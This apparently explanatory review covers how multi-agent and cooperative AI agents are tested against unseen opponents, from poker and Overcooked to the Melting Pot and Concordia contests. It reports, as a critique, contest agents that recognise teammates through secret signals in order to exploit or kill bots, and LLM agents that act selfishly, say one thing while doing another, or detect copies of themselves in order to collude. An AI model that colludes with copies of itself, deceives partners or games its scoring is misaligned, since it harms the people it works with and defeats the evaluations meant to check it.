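An agent's internal states can give clues about how it achieves its scores. *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game* (Ostrow, Yang and Seo, 2022) studied a small neural network playing matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The network trained against 310 opponents from three classes, including opponents that repeat a fixed pattern. Its opponent changed every 150 rounds, without a label to identify the new one. The researchers also tested the network against 193 opponents from five other classes.

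Against opponents that a good player could beat, the network adjusted to a switch within about 20 rounds. Its internal activity changed at about the same speed. After 20 rounds, a simple classifier could identify the class of training opponent from this activity with 95% accuracy.

A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Ostrow and colleagues also changed the part of the network's activity that identified the opponent, making it resemble the activity for another class. The network's rewards fell to chance. This suggests that it relied on the information, although any large disturbance might harm its play. Evidence that the altered network responded correctly to the substituted opponent would be more convincing.

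They then compared the activity for new opponents with the activity for known ones. For 129 of the 193 new opponents, it closely matched the activity for a particular training opponent, which they interpreted as reuse of a memorised strategy. They classified 42 as extrapolation because the activity was far from anything typical of training. The remaining 22 resembled a known class of opponent, but with new settings.

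By this measure, the network may have handled two-thirds of its new opponents with responses it had already learned, even though they came from classes it had never met. Its scores alone would not have shown this. The labels are tentative because they depend on a distance that Ostrow and colleagues chose, and similar activity may mean only that two opponents call for the same play. The researchers say that more work is needed to confirm extrapolation.

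### Combining the tests

The table shows which explanation each combination of results supports, assuming that agents can do better by adapting to the opponents in the pool and that the held-out opponents differ enough from the training ones for stored answers to fail. "Stored answers" are memorised best responses to training opponents or types.

| Held-out score | History hidden | Within a session | After a switch | What the pattern supports |
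|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No change | Flat | No period of recovery | A fixed policy that suits most of the pool |
| Low, but high against training opponents | No change | Flat | No period of recovery | A fixed policy fitted to the training pool |
| Low, but high against training opponents | Falls against training opponents | Rises only against training opponents | Recovers only against training opponents | Memorised answers to individual opponents |
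| High, but no better than the best stored answer | Falls | Rises, often in one jump | Recovers if the new opponent fits a known type | Recognition of a type, followed by a stored answer |
| High, and better than every stored answer | Falls | Rises | Recovers even if the new opponent fits no known type | A response worked out during the session |
| High | Falls | Rises | Starts well above a cold start, whoever the new opponent is | Learning about the game more than about the opponent |
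| High | Falls | Rises | Drops below a cold start and stays there | An early judgement that the agent fails to revise |

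## What makes a split between training and test opponents valid

Researchers have no agreed standard for choosing test opponents. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, notes that research groups design their own test teammates and do little to check that these are varied. Readers therefore can't compare results across papers.

A split can also be valid for one claim but not another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, testing on new fixed mixtures supports a claim about beating other fixed mixtures, but not one about beating Greenberg. Five conditions matter for almost any claim, but how strictly a split has to meet them depends on the claim.

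### Untrained opponents from a stated generator

The agent must not have trained against any test opponent, but an opponent with a new name may still play strategies the agent faced in training. In Murgoci and colleagues' Kuhn poker tests, the held-out opponent that switches styles alternates between two training opponents, the Maniac and the player who always folds. An agent that had memorised a response to each could reuse those responses in every hand against the held-out opponent, and would only have to detect the switches.

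Researchers should also state how they generated the opponents, because this limits what the result can show. StratFormer's 12 test opponents came from the same formula as its training opponents, with new random seeds and two fixed strengths of bias. Caen and colleagues also chose the training opponents to spread evenly across the test opponents' range of exploitability, from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand.

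The formula changes an opponent's play only where the equilibrium policy mixes several actions, so no opponent in either pool departs from an action that the equilibrium policy always takes, such as a call. Errors in mixing lose nothing against equilibrium play, so the equilibrium policy roughly broke even against all 12 opponents, with averages between −0.05 and 0.04. StratFormer's results therefore support a claim about new players with these six biases, but not about players who blunder, such as those in Murgoci and colleagues' Leduc pools, who lose heavily even to the equilibrium policy.

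When a study compares several training methods, a test opponent may be new to one method and familiar to another. *ConventionPlay* tests agents with three pools of partners. Each partner in the first pool follows one of the known conventions for the task. The second pool restricts what those partners can do, using the same procedure as ConventionPlay's training, which puts a rival method that never trained with restricted partners at a disadvantage. The third pool contains hand-coded partners and gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on that procedure.

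*JaxAHT* has a similar overlap. Some of its test teammates come from BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi, three methods for generating varied teammates, and it also compares agents trained with teammates from these methods. The individual teammates differ, but an agent trained with CoMeDi teammates has already practiced with the same general kind of partner as the CoMeDi teammates in the test.

### Test opponents that need different answers

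A test cannot show that an agent adapts to its opponents if one policy is the best response to all of them. Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to avoid this problem in cooperative games. It generates many candidate partners and selects a set whose best responses differ.

The candidates differ in what they like doing. In Overcooked, each one receives the ordinary game reward r plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up an onion:

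r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Here φⱼ is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the bonus or penalty for it. The weights are drawn at random within fixed limits, and only a few can be nonzero. A candidate with a bonus for picking up onions and a penalty for serving would tend to gather ingredients and leave the serving to its partner. Candidates also keep the ordinary reward, which discourages them from sabotaging the team. Each candidate trains with a partner that receives only the ordinary reward, and this partner becomes its approximate best response.

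To compare two best responses, Wang and colleagues count how often each event happens when they play with their own candidates. This gives each best response a list of counts, θ. They place the products θᵢ·θⱼ in a matrix and look for a set of candidates with a large determinant. For two candidates, the determinant is

(θ₁·θ₁)(θ₂·θ₂) − (θ₁·θ₂)²

Suppose the best response to candidate A picks up 10 onions and serves no dishes, the best response to B picks up 9 and serves 1, and the best response to C picks up none and serves 10. The determinant for A and B is 100 × 82 − 90² = 100. For A and C it is 100 × 100 − 0 = 10,000. The method therefore ranks the pair A and C far above the pair A and B, who need almost the same partner.

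Wang and colleagues repeatedly draw sets of candidates, with probability proportional to the determinant, and keep the set with the largest determinant. They then add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected candidates. Each earlier version and its best response score about half as much together as the selected candidate and its best response do. Most kitchens have 20 test partners and two have 30. To get the final score, they divide the agent's score with each partner by the score that partner's best response gets with it, then average these ratios.

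The method depends heavily on the list of events. It cannot distinguish two best responses that do the same things in a different order. Using counts also favors responses that are more active, since doubling all of C's counts would quadruple the determinant for A and C. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers have to choose the events carefully and may miss situations that matter in use.

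*JaxAHT* checks its teammates after generating them. The researchers trained a best response to most teammates and paired every teammate with every best response. If teammates need different responses, each should do well with its own best response and worse with the others. This was generally true, although some best responses also worked well with other teammates of the same type.

A low score with another teammate's best response is hard to interpret, however. The two teammates may need different plans, or the trained best response may be so brittle that it fails when its partner's behaviour changes slightly. The researchers therefore also trained a classifier to recognise each pair from its play, and it separated most of them. This is only modest evidence that the teammates need different plans, because a classifier can pick up differences that don't matter to a partner.

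Some agents that had trained with varied teammates outscored the trained best responses, probably because learning from a single difficult teammate was hard. The researchers raised their estimates of the highest possible scores accordingly. ZSC-Eval has the same weakness because it relies on trained best responses both to select partners and to score agents.

Test teammates can also be too demanding. *ROTATE* (2025) tested agents with teammates from three sources, including BRDiv, which rewards a teammate for scoring well with its own best response and badly with the best responses trained for other teammates. Taken too far, this reward produces teammates who cooperate with one partner and score close to zero with everyone else, so the researchers had to tune BRDiv to avoid them. A test with such teammates would mostly measure whether an agent could guess an arbitrary convention.

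### Settings chosen on the test pool

Test opponents can influence an agent even if it never plays them in training. For Kuhn poker, Murgoci and colleagues tried four combinations of batch size, learning rate and episode length. Of the runs that finished within the time limit, they chose the one that scored best against the seven held-out opponents. They then used the same seven to report how well the agent plays against new opponents.

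Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose four settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed random errors with standard deviation s. The highest score will exceed the true score by an average of 1.03s. With 140 settings, the excess is about 2.6s.

Some of this error comes from luck in a particular training run, and new runs with the chosen settings would remove it. The rest arises because a setting may happen to suit those seven opponents. To detect that, researchers need a third pool of opponents that they use neither for training nor for choosing settings. The bias in AlphaExploitem's Kuhn score is probably small, since there were only four combinations. If anything, it makes the drop between training and held-out opponents look smaller than it is.

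*JaxAHT* tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, and chose among them using validation teammates that appeared in neither the training nor the test pool. These teammates came from the same four methods as the learned teammates in the test pool, however, so the chosen settings could still favour partners of those kinds. Caen and colleagues also kept their test opponents out of this choice, tuning StratFormer on a separate set of opponents held out from the training population.

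Setting aside a third pool is hard when opponents are scarce, but researchers can split the training opponents again. With the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, they could choose settings by leaving out some of the 33 training programs, then test once on the ten held-out programs. Lanctot and colleagues instead appear to have chosen their main settings while training against all 43, before they began leaving programs out.

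They also tried four weights for the extra task of naming the opponent. The largest weight produced the gain of 11 to 16 points a match on the held-out programs. The benefit grew as the weight increased, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the reported figure may be slightly too high.

The same problem can develop across a field if many groups tune their agents on one public pool of opponents, which is one reason to keep test opponents secret.

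### Counting opponents instead of hands

StratFormer played 9,000 hands against each of its 12 test opponents, or 108,000 in total. Its average gain over the equilibrium policy was 0.106 big blinds a hand. The precision of this average depends on what it is meant to estimate.

If the question is how StratFormer would do against the same 12 opponents with new cards, the estimate is precise. Caen and colleagues give a 95% margin of error for each opponent. Assuming the errors are independent, the margin for the average is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, divided by 12:

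0.168 / 12 = 0.014

The interval is therefore about 0.09 to 0.12. But a test on held-out opponents is usually meant to show how the agent would do against others like them. For that purpose, each opponent supplies one observation, however many hands it plays. The 12 gains add up to 1.270, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.674. The calculation is

mean = 1.270 / 12 = 0.106

standard deviation = √(0.674 / 11) = 0.248

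standard error = 0.248 / √12 = 0.071

95% interval = 0.106 ± 2.20 × 0.071 = −0.05 to 0.26

The factor 2.20 comes from the t distribution, which accounts for there being only 12 observations. Playing more hands would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

| What counts as one observation | Mean gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, with the same 12 opponents | 0.106 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
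| Opponents | 0.106 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Opponents, without the strong wild raiser | 0.041 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Kinds of bias | 0.106 | −0.10 to 0.32 |

In the third row, leaving out one opponent, the strong version of the wild raiser, cuts the mean gain by more than half. The last row counts the mild and strong versions of each bias as one observation, because two opponents with the same bias are unlikely to provide independent evidence.

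These intervals are only rough guides. The formula assumes that the opponents are a random sample from a larger population, but Caen and colleagues picked six biases and two strengths to cover a range of exploitability. An interval based on so few results is also unreliable when one of them is far from the rest. A simpler check is to count the successes. StratFormer gained against eight of the 12 opponents, and 12 tosses of a fair coin produce eight or more heads about 19% of the time.

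Caen and colleagues could easily avoid most of these problems, because their formula can generate as many opponents as they want. If the mean and spread stayed the same, about 24 randomly drawn opponents would put the lower end of the interval above zero. The result would still apply only to opponents from that formula.

Jing and colleagues use partners as the unit. They average 100 episodes with each test partner, then report the mean and standard deviation over five partners of the same family. In one kitchen, their agents' scores with a family of partners that work like an assembly line had a mean of 12.0 and a standard deviation of 6.5, so even partners from one family can produce very different scores. *JaxAHT* resamples its results separately for each teammate. This keeps the list of teammates fixed, so its intervals don't show how much the scores would change with other teammates.

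Repeated splits make good use of a set of opponents but do not add to it. Lanctot and colleagues' 50 splits amount to 500 tests, but the evidence comes from only 43 programs, each left out about 12 times on average.

### Opponents like those expected in use

A pool can meet all these conditions and still contain the wrong opponents. Murgoci and colleagues based their opponents on styles that poker players recognise, such as the maniac and the calling station. But in Leduc, these opponents choose actions with fixed probabilities that don't depend on their own earlier actions in the hand. Human players with the same reputations would presumably vary their play more, and some would notice when an opponent began to exploit them.

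Researchers can check the resemblance by comparing how test opponents and real players behave. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners with limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. Each partner works with the agent on a task that neither can complete alone. In preliminary results, the partners behaved within a similar range to real players but did not reproduce the full variation between people. A pool like this may represent typical players well but miss unusual ones.

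### New draws, new generators or human partners

Researchers disagree most about how different the test opponents should be from the training opponents. Some, including Caen and colleagues, accept new draws from the generator that produced the training opponents. The generator can supply a large random sample, and a low score is easier to interpret because the test opponents differ from the training ones only by chance.

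Wang and colleagues consider tests with held-out self-play partners unreliable. They compared two pools of self-play partners trained with different seeds and found them similar. Several popular methods train an agent with a pool of self-play partners, so a second pool made in the same way would not be a demanding test of those methods.

Jing and colleagues train agents with learned partners and test them with hand-written ones because, they argue, an agent could otherwise succeed by interpolating between similar policies. There is some evidence that changing how partners are generated affects comparisons between methods. In the study of partners with physiological limits, agents trained with those partners did as well as the strongest alternatives in cross-play, and their scores did not fall when the researchers changed how they generated partners. Agents from two established methods, population-based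 training and fictitious co-play, did worse after the change.

Test partners from a different generator can still make an uninformative test. In four of Jing and colleagues' six familiar kitchens, the score depended largely on the partner. Agents from the two main training methods averaged between 0 and 40 points, depending on the family of partner. An agent acting at random was never more than about five points behind, so the test could hardly distinguish a good agent from a bad one. Only a best response to each partner would show whether a better agent could have scored more.

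Across all six kitchens, the two kinds of agent averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and the random agent averaged 7.4. The switch to hand-written partners is unlikely to be the main cause of this failure, because Jing and colleagues found the same basic failure when they tested the agents with held-out learned partners. It is worth running both kinds of test, since a strict split alone can't show why an agent failed.

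Other researchers regard human partners as the standard, at least for agents meant to work with people. Wang and colleagues call humans a kind of perfect test partner, but add that human tests are expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. They compare the main types of partner below, where "unseen" means unlike the training partners and "suited to use" means able to represent the partners an agent will meet in practice.

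| Test partners | Repeatable | Cost | Unseen | Diverse | Suited to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | No | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that imitate humans | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Yes | Low | No | No | No |
| Agents trained to coordinate | Yes | Low | No | No | No |
| Hand-written specialists | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Randomly initialised agents | Yes | Low | Yes | No | No |
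| ZSC-Eval partners | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, which gets the best mark in every column. Some of the other marks are debatable. For example, the table lists hand-written partners as diverse, but Wang and colleagues warn in their appendix that such partners may not be diverse enough.

### Agreement with human tests

Wang and colleagues also provide more direct evidence. They ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents worked with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then compared this ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partner. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which for five methods is

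1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. All the rankings put plain self-play last, which raises every correlation that is below 1. The second figure in each cell below is recalculated without self-play.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring: five methods / four | Counter Circuit: five methods / four |
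|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Program that imitates humans | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.10 / −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval agreed best with the human results overall, but it tied with the imitation program in one kitchen, so its advantage over that program comes only from the other. Two random rankings of four methods match exactly one time in 24. The human ranking is also an estimate and could change with different participants.

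The case against self-play partners is stronger. In Counter Circuit, a method called COLE came first when tested with them, but people ranked it fourth. *JaxAHT* separately found that COLE agents did best with teammates trained by self-play, and suggests that COLE's training partners resemble those teammates. A pool of self-play partners can therefore favour a method that trained with similar partners.

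### Programs that stand in for people

Programs that imitate people, called human proxies, are a compromise between testing with artificial partners and testing with people. The simplest kind uses behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what people did in recorded games. A clone may play badly in situations that were rare in the recordings, and a single clone tends to blend many people's habits into one policy. Playing more games with the same clone also doesn't test the agent with more partners.

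Newer proxies are also trained with reinforcement learning to score well while staying close to recorded human play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used this approach for Hanabi and reports that its proxies play better than pure imitations while still behaving like people. *JaxAHT* used a similar approach for a food-gathering game, with data from 1,299 games by 180 participants. These proxies are easy to test with and give repeatable results, but their skill and human-like behaviour are not enough to show that tests with them would rank agents the same way as tests with people. Showing that requires a comparison with human tests, such as the one Wang and colleagues made.

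In tests with people, differences in player skill and agent speed can distort the results. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) recruited 119 people online to play a four-minute round with each of three agents, which largely cancelled out differences in skill between people. The researchers also limited how fast the agents could act, so that speed alone would not decide the result. Their own agent scored significantly higher than the other two.

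The researchers excluded inactive participants and those who failed attention checks. Judging from the published statistics, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings. The sample therefore represents attentive online recruits, who may differ from an agent's eventual users. People also adapt to the agent as they play, so a rising score could come from either the people or the agent.

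Reporting several tests separately is one way to handle the disagreement. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests its agents with their own training partners, in cross-play, with partners from other methods, with a behaviour-cloned human proxy and with real people. In the human tests, it also counts how often players block each other and asks participants to rate the collaboration. Readers can then use the test that fits their purpose and easily see when a method does well in only one.

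Researchers still do not know how well tests without human partners predict results with human partners outside a few Overcooked kitchens. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a planned study that will compare rankings from cross-play with those from human partners on its own task.

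## Benchmarks that keep their test partners hidden

Researchers can't tune their agents on the test partners if the group running the test builds those partners and keeps them secret. A 2023 contest did this with Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind.

DeepMind had earlier tested agents against hidden opponents on a small scale in *OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced Running With Scissors, in which two players walk around a grid and pick up rock, paper and scissors tokens. Each player sees only the area close by. When one tags the other, the game ends and the tokens each has collected determine the payoff by the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

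The researchers trained agents by self-play, then tested them against specialists they had never met. The researchers had trained these specialists with a bonus of 10 for each token of one kind and a penalty of 5 for any other. Two standard types of agent scored barely above chance against the specialists. Both types learned to beat the specialists when trained against them directly, so self-play had failed to prepare the agents for opponents they could have learned to beat.

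A third type, OPRE, learned to infer what its opponent was collecting and to choose a reply. After self-play, it won most of the matches it could have won with direct training, but by smaller margins. For example, if the opponent holds only rock, a player with only paper earns the full payoff of 1, while a player with half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors earns ½ − ¼ = ¼. Both win, but the second player would lose less to an opponent with scissors. OPRE had learned this cautious style by playing copies of itself, which were much stronger than the specialists.

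### Residents and visitors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a general benchmark with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

Each game has a substrate, which is its map, objects and rules. Researchers can train agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method. These agents are called the focal population. The benchmark then tests them in scenarios, each of which combines the substrate with a background population of bots that the agents have never met. Because the agents already know the substrate, a drop in their score is probably due to the unfamiliar bots rather than the surroundings.

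In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots. These scenarios usually test whether a group's way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, who may need to notice and follow local customs. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a company making self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

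Clean Up, a game for seven players, shows why the number of focal players matters. Players earn points by eating apples, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning the river earns no points. One player who never cleans does little harm, but the apples run out if nobody cleans. In one resident scenario, the visiting bots only eat, so the focal players have to keep the river clean themselves. In one visitor scenario, the bots take turns cleaning, and the focal players have to adapt to that arrangement.

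The tester draws focal players at random from the submitted population, so a research team cannot decide in advance which agent will clean. A third mode, called universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal agent. In a game about running chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well in self-play and with bots but poorly under universalisation, because some had learned roles that depended on others doing a different job.

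The early results also included agents with good training scores and poor test scores. One example came from a version of the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation earns the highest reward but cooperating is risky because others may not. Some agents were trained to maximise the group's average reward, and others to maximise their own. Their self-play scores were similar, but in the test scenarios the agents trained on the group's reward scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

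### How the bots are made

Leibo and colleagues make the bots in three steps. The first is specification, in which a designer decides how a bot should behave and chooses rewards to produce that behaviour. The designer can reward a bot for any event the software records, such as one player zapping another. Training a bot to clean a river this way is much easier than training the focal agents, which have to learn from the images on their screens and the apples they eat.

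When a behaviour is too complex to train with a single reward, the designer trains a "puppet", a network that can pursue several goals, and writes a short script that switches between them. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning.

The second step is to train the bots, which also have to handle focal agents that did not exist during their training. Designers therefore train them alongside some agents that receive only the game's ordinary reward and so are likely to resemble future focal agents. Designers usually leave these training partners out of the final scenario.

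In the third step, quality control, designers watch each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and reject it if it does not behave as intended. This check can confirm that a bot cleans when others clean, but not that focal players must cooperate with it to score well.

Melting Pot's standard scenarios are public, so only a rule stops researchers from training on them. Agapiou and colleagues chose settings partly by the scores of agents trained directly in test scenarios, but not by how well their agents did with unfamiliar bots.

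### What the score counts

The main score is the average reward of the focal players. In a scenario with N players, m of them focal, it is

score = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all N players, where cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot. The term E[Rᵢ] is player i's average total reward over many episodes, with focal players drawn from one population and bots from the other.

The score does not include the bots' points. Suppose five focal players share a game of Clean Up with two bots. If all seven earn 10 points, the score is 10. If the focal players instead earn 12 points each while the bots earn nothing, the score rises to 12, although the total for all seven players falls from 70 to 60.

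Agapiou and colleagues say they made this choice because they wanted one measure for every game, and the total reward of all players is always zero in a zero-sum game. Like Leibo and colleagues before them, they propose the bots' average reward and how evenly the reward is spread as secondary measures.

Rewards also differ in size between games, so Agapiou and colleagues rescale the results in each scenario:

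(agent's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Scores are rescaled so that the lowest usually belongs to an agent that acts at random and the highest to one that trained in the test scenario itself. In several scenarios, however, the agent that trained there did no better than random play, which made the other agents look better than they were. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent got a high rescaled score, although none had learned to cooperate.

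### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. It used four games, the first of which was Clean Up. In the second, eight players collected tokens for cooperating or defecting and met in pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. In the third, sixteen players with different favourite berries all benefited if most of the field was planted in one colour. In the fourth, nine players claimed walls for points and could break into each other's rooms.

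The organisers created 51 hidden scenarios. AIcrowd, the site that hosted the contest, told entrants that performance on hidden scenarios would decide the winners.

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could see | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Scores and the bots' code | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
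| Final | All 51 hidden | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The baselines were the agents from *Melting Pot 2.0*. The share of teams that beat the best baseline rose from 11% to 35% between the first two phases, but only because 50 teams dropped out. The counts also don't measure how much any team's score changed when it faced new bots.

The practice phase exposed part of the final test. For ten days, teams could adjust their agents after seeing their scores on 12 hidden scenarios, which were later among the 51 in the final test. Teams couldn't see the bots, but they could keep any changes that raised their scores. Choosing an agent's settings by its scores against the test opponents causes the same problem.

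The effect on the ranking was probably small. Raising a team's score by 0.1 on those 12 scenarios alone would raise its average over all 51 by only about 0.02. Ranking the teams on the other 39 scenarios would have removed the problem, but Trivedi and colleagues do not report such a ranking.

A second, smaller source of bias was that each team could enter up to three versions of its agents in the final, and only the best result counted. As in choosing between settings, the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But the long final phase kept random errors small, and the 95% intervals for the leading teams barely overlapped.

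The hidden bots were new but not very different from the public ones. The organisers made both in the same way, varying details such as the number of focal players and the mixture of bots. They later concluded that the hidden scenarios may have been more similar to the public ones than they had expected.

### Signals between teammates

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. It refined the rules by watching how they performed.

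In the game with rooms, its agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. Any neighbour that doesn't perform the sequence must be a bot, so the agents take walls from it and try to shoot it. In Clean Up, the agents first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only eat. The cleaners stop when they have recently seen two or three other players in the water, which leaves the work to any bots that clean.

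Two other leading teams used similar signals. Monkey_king's agents also lined up in Clean Up to count their teammates before dividing the work. In the game with rooms, rookie's agents began by painting only the middle of each wall to recognise one another.

None of these signals required any knowledge of the hidden bots. Secrecy stops a team from memorising how a particular bot plays, but Marlshmallows' agents only had to recognise each other and treat everyone else as an outsider. The final test used partners that the agents had not met, as intended, but it still rewarded teams for exploiting those partners.

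The bots often did badly when the focal players did well, especially against focal players that followed hand-written rules. In one recorded episode, two focal agents kill the only bot and then divide its territory. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the contest score measured only whether agents achieved their goals.

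The organisers acknowledge these problems. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, and had not accounted for hand-written agents. They also found that the top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, and say that ranking teams on each game separately would have discouraged this. They recommend several measures of social welfare for future contests.

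The organisers still consider the contest a success, and there are good reasons to agree. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page lists driving progress in cooperative AI as one of its aims, and several entries based on reinforcement learning beat the published baselines. The team ranking stayed the same when the organisers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few extreme episodes did not decide it, although a stable ranking can still measure the wrong ability.

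### Ability profiles

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate cooperative ability from other reasons for a high score. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 hidden scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and those not associated with lower scores, leaving seven.

For each entry, their model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j and a base chance ρ, which stands for how well the entry does when a demand is absent. All of these lie between 0 and 1. In scenario i, the factor for demand j is

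λᵢⱼ = θⱼ if the demand is present, and ρ if it is absent

The expected score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the product of the seven factors. An entry with ρ = 0.95 would average 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the demands. If the scenario had one demand and the entry's ability to meet it were 0.5, its average would fall to 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37.

High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances and were stronger in some of the seven abilities, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and cooperating with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. They note that this fits the winner's use of rules tailored to each game, and that several trained entries had similarly high base chances.

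The link between base chance (ρ) and score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly follows from how the model is built. Most scenarios have few of the seven demands, so most of the factors in each product are ρ, and an entry can hardly get a high average without a high ρ. Lowering ρ from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the expected score in a scenario with no demands from 0.70 to 0.48. A scenario with none of the seven demands may also require a kind of cooperation that the model leaves out. The researchers excluded some entries from the profiles because the model predicted their results poorly.

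The public scenarios provide more direct support. In one, the focal players visit bots that always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where a visitor earns the most by defecting every time. In another, they visit a Clean Up population that cleans unselfishly, so a visitor who only eats should do very well. The organisers chose scenarios in which agents could achieve their goals while helping others, but agents could often achieve them without helping anyone.

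Tešić and colleagues recommend labels that overlap less and demands that appear in more scenarios. These changes would make the profiles more reliable, but a selfish agent could still win unless the scoring also changed.

### Concordia

The successor contest, held in 2024, was meant to use scenarios in which an agent could do well only by finding ways for everyone to gain. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and results. The agents were language models that played by writing their attempted actions in plain English, and a program called the game master decided what happened next.

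There were five kinds of game:

- contestants on a reality show play a series of social dilemmas
- friends choose which pub to visit
- fruit merchants haggle over prices
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders

Designers did not know the setting, the other players or the life story their agent would receive, a condition the organisers call a "veil of ignorance". The 14 hidden scenarios changed the time, place and number of players and introduced new background characters, again in resident and visitor modes. A few included uncooperative characters to check that agents would not cooperate blindly.

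Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which current models far surpass. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as the agent's memory and the questions the model had to answer before the agent acted. The contest therefore compared agent designs rather than models, and its scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

The contest drew 197 people, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest result possible in each scenario. A stubborn partner may put the highest result out of reach, so the score probably understates how much of the achievable result the agents got. Only five agents clearly beat the baseline, a simple "rational agent" that the organisers supplied. Common failures included losing track of the task and acting selfishly. Participants also reported agents that said one thing and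 did another.

Before the contest began, Smith and colleagues labelled the games with the skills they were meant to require. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in games labelled for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark tests cooperation. But with only five kinds of game, it is hard to separate the effect of a skill from the effect of the game that requires it. For example, only the reality show is labelled for following conventions, so agents may have scored worse there for some other reason.

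The contest ended with a tournament in which the five top-ranked agents and the baseline played one another. In the first round, against the organisers' characters, in2ai_megamind had ranked first or second under each of five ranking methods. In the tournament, it came last by Elo rating, below the baseline, and fourth by three other methods. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had ranked fourth by Elo in the first round and as low as thirteenth by another method.

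This reversal suggests that success with one group's characters is a poor guide to success with agents from other designers. The evidence is limited because only six agents took part and the first-round ratings were close. These two agents were 24 points apart in that round, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated one would win about 53% of the time.

Some teams again tried to recognise their own agents. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself so that they could cooperate, and Sherlock changed its strategy when it detected likely allies. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, counting the baseline, so the idea was less successful than it had been in Melting Pot. Copies may have been harder to identify in conversation than in a game where agents could perform a fixed sequence of moves. The scoring may also have rewarded identifying them less.

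Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. But some participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, and the hidden scenarios may have been harder. Running the final agents and the baseline on both sets of scenarios with the same model would help separate these explanations.
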